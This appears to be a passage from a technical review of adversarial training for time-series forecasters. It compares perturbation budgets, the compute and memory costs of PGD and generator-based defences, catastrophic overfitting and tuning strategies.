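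Later evidence on increasing the budget during training is mixed. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) proposes a growing budget for pretrained image classifiers, which take longer to adapt to a new task when the perturbations are stronger. *FrameShield* (2025), on detecting unusual events in video, found no significant improvement over a fixed budget. In reinforcement learning, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) calls a schedule important for convergence when an agent and a learned adversary train alternately. One of its adversaries passes its output through a tanh function and multiplies it by the current size limit. This adversary is similar to the perturbation generator for forecasters, but it caps the size of the perturbations, which the published forecasting defence does not.

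*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) shrinks the perturbation budget automatically. Whenever the attacked loss falls below the clean loss, it divides the budget by ten, repeating this until the attack raises the loss. This catches attacks that are too large, since a single gradient step can overshoot and land where the loss is lower.

None of these experiments involves a forecaster, and there appears to be no published test of a growing budget in forecasting. For a linear forecaster, a schedule that ends at the same budget shouldn't change the final solution, because the training problem is convex. Any benefit would have to come from the nonconvex loss of a neural network, so the image and control results justify trying a schedule but don't give much reason to expect that it would improve a forecaster.

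### Choosing a budget

The smallest budget worth training on is the ordinary measurement error. If a meter is accurate to 0.1 kilowatt-hours, the forecaster should tolerate errors of that size with or without an attacker. The largest useful budget is the biggest change that passes both the range checks and the detector at the false-alarm rate the operator accepts. The best way to find it is to attack the system with the detector running. The number of series perturbed should depend on how many an intruder could access, for example all the meters that share a gateway.

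The next step is to train several forecasters at budgets between these two values, plus one without adversarial training. The attack's step size should be chosen as carefully as the budget. In *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022), halving the step size at the same nominal budget raised clean accuracy from 28.8% to 72.9%, and accuracy under an attack of the same size from 13.9% to 19.5%. Training should also be repeated several times at each budget, since RDAT's results varied considerably between runs.

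A model can fail completely under attack even when its clean error looks acceptable. *SORA* (2026) compares fast training methods for image classifiers at four perturbation budgets. At the largest budget, one method produced a classifier with 74.9% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under PGD. Plotting clean error against attacked error, with one point per forecaster, makes such a failure obvious.

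Experiments should evaluate each forecaster at every test budget, including budgets larger than the one used in training. This table gives the resulting average squared errors for the one-input forecaster solved earlier, against an attacker who knows the outcome.

| Size limit in training | Clean | Attack of 0.1 | Attack of 0.5 | Attack of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 1.63 |
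| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Always predicting the average would score 1.00 in every column. The forecaster trained with a budget of 1.0 barely beats this score under the strongest attack, and under an attack of 0.5 it does worse than the undefended forecaster. Including a constant forecast in the plot shows when a budget has become too large to be useful.

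The choice of budget also depends on how often attacks occur. If attacks have size 0.5 and only average squared error matters, training at 0.5 beats no defence only when attackers alter more than about 40% of windows. Training at 0.1 gives less protection but reduces clean accuracy so little that it beats no defence once attackers alter about 5% of windows. A real attacker may strike when errors do the most harm, which would justify a larger budget than these averages suggest.

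Tests beyond the training budget should change the form of the attack as well as its size. For a forecaster trained on PGD with five series, that means doubling the size limit, attacking more series, keeping one perturbation per timestamp, and scaling all readings together as in the model-free attack. A gradual, plausible drift across neighbouring series is also worth testing because norm-bounded training handled this kind of attack worst in traffic forecasting.

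## What the training costs

Choosing a budget by experiment means training several forecasters, and adversarial training adds computation to each run. Liu and colleagues do not report training times or memory use for the mini-max defence, so the estimates below come from counting operations.

### Counting one round

A recurrent forecaster such as DeepVAR processes a window one time step at a time. One unit of work here is the network's forward calculation for one time step of one window. With the electricity settings (a window of 96 steps and a horizon of 24), scoring a known outcome takes 120 units. Calculating the gradients backwards then takes roughly twice as long as the forward calculation, because the program needs gradients for the network's internal values as well as its parameters. An ordinary likelihood update therefore takes about 360 units per window. Training on random noise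 adds only 960 random draws, which take almost no time.

PGD with K inner steps takes K forward and backward passes to find the perturbation and one more to update the forecaster. The inner steps don't use parameter gradients, so an implementation can skip computing those gradients, which reduces each inner step to about two-thirds of the compute of an ordinary training step. With K = 10, training then takes 7.7 times as much compute as ordinary training, instead of 11 times.

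In the alternating defence, the attack step reads the altered window once and then draws n sample paths of 24 steps each. Counting the backward pass, this takes

$$2\,(96 + 24n)$$

units, or 240 for one path and 4,992 for a hundred. The attack step costs more than the likelihood step once n reaches four. Liu and colleagues drew a hundred paths to estimate quantiles in their tests, but they give no number for the attack step in training.

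| Training method | Finding the perturbation | Updating the forecaster | Total relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 0 | 360 | 1.0 |
| Random noise | almost 0 | 360 | 1.0 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 1,200 | 360 | 4.3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 2,400 | 360 | 7.7 |
| Generator, 1 path | 240 | 360 | 1.7 |
| Generator, 100 paths | 4,992 | 360 | 14.9 |

The table leaves out the generator network's computation, which runs forward in both halves of the round and backward in one. If the generator requires as much computation per time step as the forecaster, it adds 384 units, and the one-path version requires 2.7 times as much computation as ordinary training.

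An attack step with one path takes as much compute as one inner step of PGD. A generator that needs five attack steps per likelihood step therefore takes at least as much compute as five-step PGD, even before counting its own network. It saves compute only if it can keep up with the forecaster in fewer steps, and with too few, the forecaster may train against weak attacks.

### Why sampling is expensive

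The likelihood step scores known values, but the attack step has to sample each hour before it can predict the next, and the gradient then passes back through all 24 sampled values. A hundred paths take about 21 times the work of one path, but usually much less than 21 times as long, because a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many paths in parallel. The time gap between the two steps may be larger for an autoregressive transformer, which can score all 24 known outcomes in one parallel pass but still has to sample new ones one after another.

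A program can make the generator's gradient more accurate by drawing more perturbations or more paths per perturbation. Let A be the variance of the gradient between perturbations and B the variance between paths that share a perturbation. A new perturbation requires reading the window again, at four times the cost of a new path. For a fixed amount of work, the most accurate choice is

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{96\,B}{24\,A}} = 2\sqrt{B/A}.$$

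If the two variances, A and B, are equal, two paths per perturbation is best. A hundred paths would be best only if B were 2,500 times A, so one or two paths is a sensible default.

### Memory

To compute gradients, a program keeps the network's internal values from every forward step until the backward pass has used them. Suppose a forecaster stores 1,000 numbers per time step, at four bytes each, and trains on 32 windows at once. An ordinary update stores 120 steps per window, or about 15 megabytes in total. An attack step with a hundred paths stores 2,496 steps per window, or about 320 megabytes in total. This increase is manageable for a small recurrent network but could be a serious obstacle for a large pretrained forecaster.

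Processing the paths in groups of ten and adding up the gradients cuts this memory by 87%. The program has to reread the window for each group, which raises the work by 35%. The result is the same because the generator's objective is an average over paths.

PGD needs little more memory than ordinary training because it can discard the stored values after each inner step and keep only the perturbation. A generator also needs memory for its own parameters. It outputs a mean and a spread for each of the 960 inputs, so a final layer fed by 100 hidden units has about 194,000 parameters. This layer takes about 3 megabytes, including the gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each parameter.

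### Measured times

In *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) timed a learned attack generator against other attacks on forecasters. Their generator is a small convolutional network that imitates a slow search-based attack. The search changes one value per window and repeatedly queries the forecaster to find the most damaging change. These are the times to attack one window of a small recurrent forecaster:

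| Attack | Time per window |
|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | about 0.004 seconds |
| BIM, 200 steps | about 2 seconds |
| Search | 3.5 seconds (electricity) to 16 seconds (oil) |
| Learned generator | within 1 second |

The generator's time doesn't include the time spent making its training data. It was trained on 100 windows that the search had already attacked, and those attacks take nearly six minutes on the electricity data. If the generator needs a full second per window, it has to attack another 140 windows before it saves any time over the search.

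The generator also does less damage than the search. With the largest budget, the search raised the recurrent forecaster's relative error on electricity from 0.541 to 0.883, while the generator raised it only to 0.620. On the exchange-rate and oil data, the generator chose the same time step as the search at most 20% of the time. This weakness may not apply to the mini-max generator, which learns from the forecaster's gradients instead of copying another attack. Xiao and colleagues did not use their generator to train a defence.

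These times may explain why defenders train on gradient attacks rather than searches. Liu and colleagues' electricity data contain 5,671 possible windows. At the speeds above, attacking them one at a time would take about 23 seconds with a single gradient step, under ten minutes with ten BIM steps and five and a half hours with the search. Training repeats these attacks on every pass through the data. Processing windows in batches would make the gradient attacks much faster.

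For their complete defence, Bhardwaj and colleagues created and adversarially fine-tuned a pool of transformers, which took between 6 and 91 times as long as training the original model. Confining the noise to one part of the network added less than 1.1%. The pool contains many models, so its training time overstates how long it would take to make a single forecaster robust.

For RDAT, the traffic defence that learns which sensors to perturb, Liu, Zhang and Liu list a server with 14 GPUs but give no training times, so the computation has to be estimated from their algorithm. The sensor-selection policy did best with 30 inner iterations per forecaster update. Each iteration compares the forecaster's loss under two selections of sensors, for a total of 60 forward passes. They calculate these losses with random perturbations; using five-step PGD instead would take the equivalent of 660 forward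 passes, or 11 times as much computation. Once the policy is fixed, each update takes about 4.7 times the computation of an ordinary one, plus one pass through the policy network. Plain five-step PGD takes 4.3 times the computation of an ordinary update, so self-distillation adds little.

### Shortcuts from image recognition

In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues sped up adversarial training for image classifiers by computing the gradients for both the parameters and the input in one backward pass. Their method updates the model and the perturbation together, and repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can grow stronger. With eight repeats, training makes 10 passes through the data instead of 80, so the total work is about the same as in ordinary training. They reported robustness comparable to PGD training on small images, with training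 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods.

A forecaster trained on log-probability could use this method directly, but the method appears to be untested in forecasting. As published, the mini-max defence can't use it because its two players have different objectives. If both used the log-probability, one backward pass would be enough for both, with no need to sample paths. But the players would then update simultaneously, and in the simple product game simultaneous updates made them spiral away from the solution.

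In *Fast is Better than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter went back to the single gradient-sign step but started it from a random point within the budget. They trained a CIFAR10 classifier to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, compared with ten hours for the method of Shafahi and colleagues. For the forecaster above, one-step training would take 1.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, the same as a generator with one path.

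Wong and colleagues also described a failure they called catastrophic overfitting, in which a classifier's accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to almost zero while its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. A one-input example shows how this can happen. Suppose the size limit is 0.1 and the loss for a positive change δ is

$$L(\delta) = 0.2 + 400\,\delta\,(0.1-\delta).$$

The slope at zero is 40, so a one-step attack from zero moves to 0.1, where the loss is again 0.2. The training loss therefore looks low, even though a change of 0.05 raises the loss to 1.2. Starting the attack from a random point makes this harder for the model to exploit, but later work on image classifiers found that it doesn't prevent the collapse at larger budgets. One fast method failed completely in *SORA*, which shows that the problem persisted in 2026.

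Xiao and colleagues compared 200-step BIM with a single gradient-sign step across four datasets, three networks and two budgets. The errors under the two attacks were within 2% of each other in 22 of 24 cases, which makes one-step attacks look promising for forecasters. However, the tests used undefended forecasters, so they don't show whether training would avoid the collapse, which happens when a model adapts to the one-step attack during training.

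Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned forecasters on one-step attacks, but they tested each pool under the same type of attack used to train it. A pool trained on one-step attacks could therefore collapse under PGD without the results showing it. When using one-step training, it is worth running PGD on a small sample of windows after every pass through the data and returning to an earlier checkpoint if the error under attack jumps.

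### Fine-tuning a trained forecaster

Attacks early in training are mostly wasted, because the forecaster can't yet predict well even from clean data. Fine-tuning a forecaster that has already trained on clean windows avoids this. Anand and Pappas fine-tuned theirs on batches of 1,000 attacked windows, about 3% of the training data.

The paper doesn't report running times or the number of fine-tuning rounds, but an example shows how much computation fine-tuning can save. Suppose ordinary training makes 50 passes through 33,000 windows, and fine-tuning then runs for ten rounds with ten attack steps per window. Each attack step in the paper's algorithm makes a forecast, computes a gradient and makes another forecast to check the alarm. The ten rounds would add about 7% to the computation of ordinary training, whereas using ten-step PGD from the start would multiply it by 7.7. Reusing the second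 forecast at the start of the next attack step would cut the attack's computation by about a third.

The same approach would suit the mini-max defence. If only the last tenth of training alternates with a generator, the whole run takes 1.07 times the compute of ordinary training when it uses one path and 2.4 times when it uses a hundred, excluding the generator network. The generator would need some training first, because an untrained one would give the forecaster little more than random noise. Fine-tuning after training on clean data reduced the state-space forecasters' error under attack only modestly, and a short run may leave a forecaster close to its original, vulnerable parameters. A few longer runs would show whether the short run stopped too early.

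### The cost of each forecast

The mini-max defence adds no computation to a forecast, because the operator discards the generator after training. PGD training, noise training and RDAT also add none.

Smoothing runs the forecaster on many noisy copies of each window. An ordinary DeepVAR forecast with a hundred paths processes the window once and takes 2,496 units. A smoothed forecast that draws one path from each of a hundred noisy windows takes 12,000 units, nearly five times as many. Drawing a hundred paths from each noisy window takes a hundred times as many units as the ordinary forecast. The pool of Bhardwaj and colleagues also takes more computation and storage, since the operator has to store several models and average their outputs for every forecast.

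None of this is likely to matter for ten electricity meters and one forecast an hour. It could matter for a large pretrained model or a system that updates thousands of forecasts every second.

### Tuning

Adversarial training requires tuning the generator's learning rate and the defender's choice of budget, as well as the forecaster's learning rate. Trying three values of each, with three repeats of every combination, takes 81 training runs. With one path per attack step, those runs take as much computation as 135 ordinary runs. Tuning an undefended forecaster's single learning rate in the same way takes nine ordinary runs.

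PGD has no second learning rate to tune. Three learning rates, three budgets and three repeats make 27 runs, which at ten steps each take as much compute as 207 ordinary runs. Tuning therefore reduces the generator's compute advantage over PGD from a factor of 4.6 per round to about 1.5 overall. The advantage grows again if the defender also tunes PGD's step size.

Evaluation can take more compute than training. A 100-step PGD attack on 1,000 validation windows takes as much work as 13 ordinary training passes through 5,000 windows, and it must be repeated for each checkpoint being compared. A ten-step attack on 200 windows takes about a quarter of one pass, so the defender can run it regularly and use the stronger attack only on the few best checkpoints.

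Searching in stages also saves compute. The defender can choose the forecaster's learning rate on clean data in three runs, then try nine combinations of generator learning rate and budget once each, and repeat only the best three twice more. With one path per attack step, this takes about as much compute as 28 ordinary runs, instead of 135. The learning rate that works best on clean data may be too high once the generator is added, so at least one of the final repeats should use a lower one.
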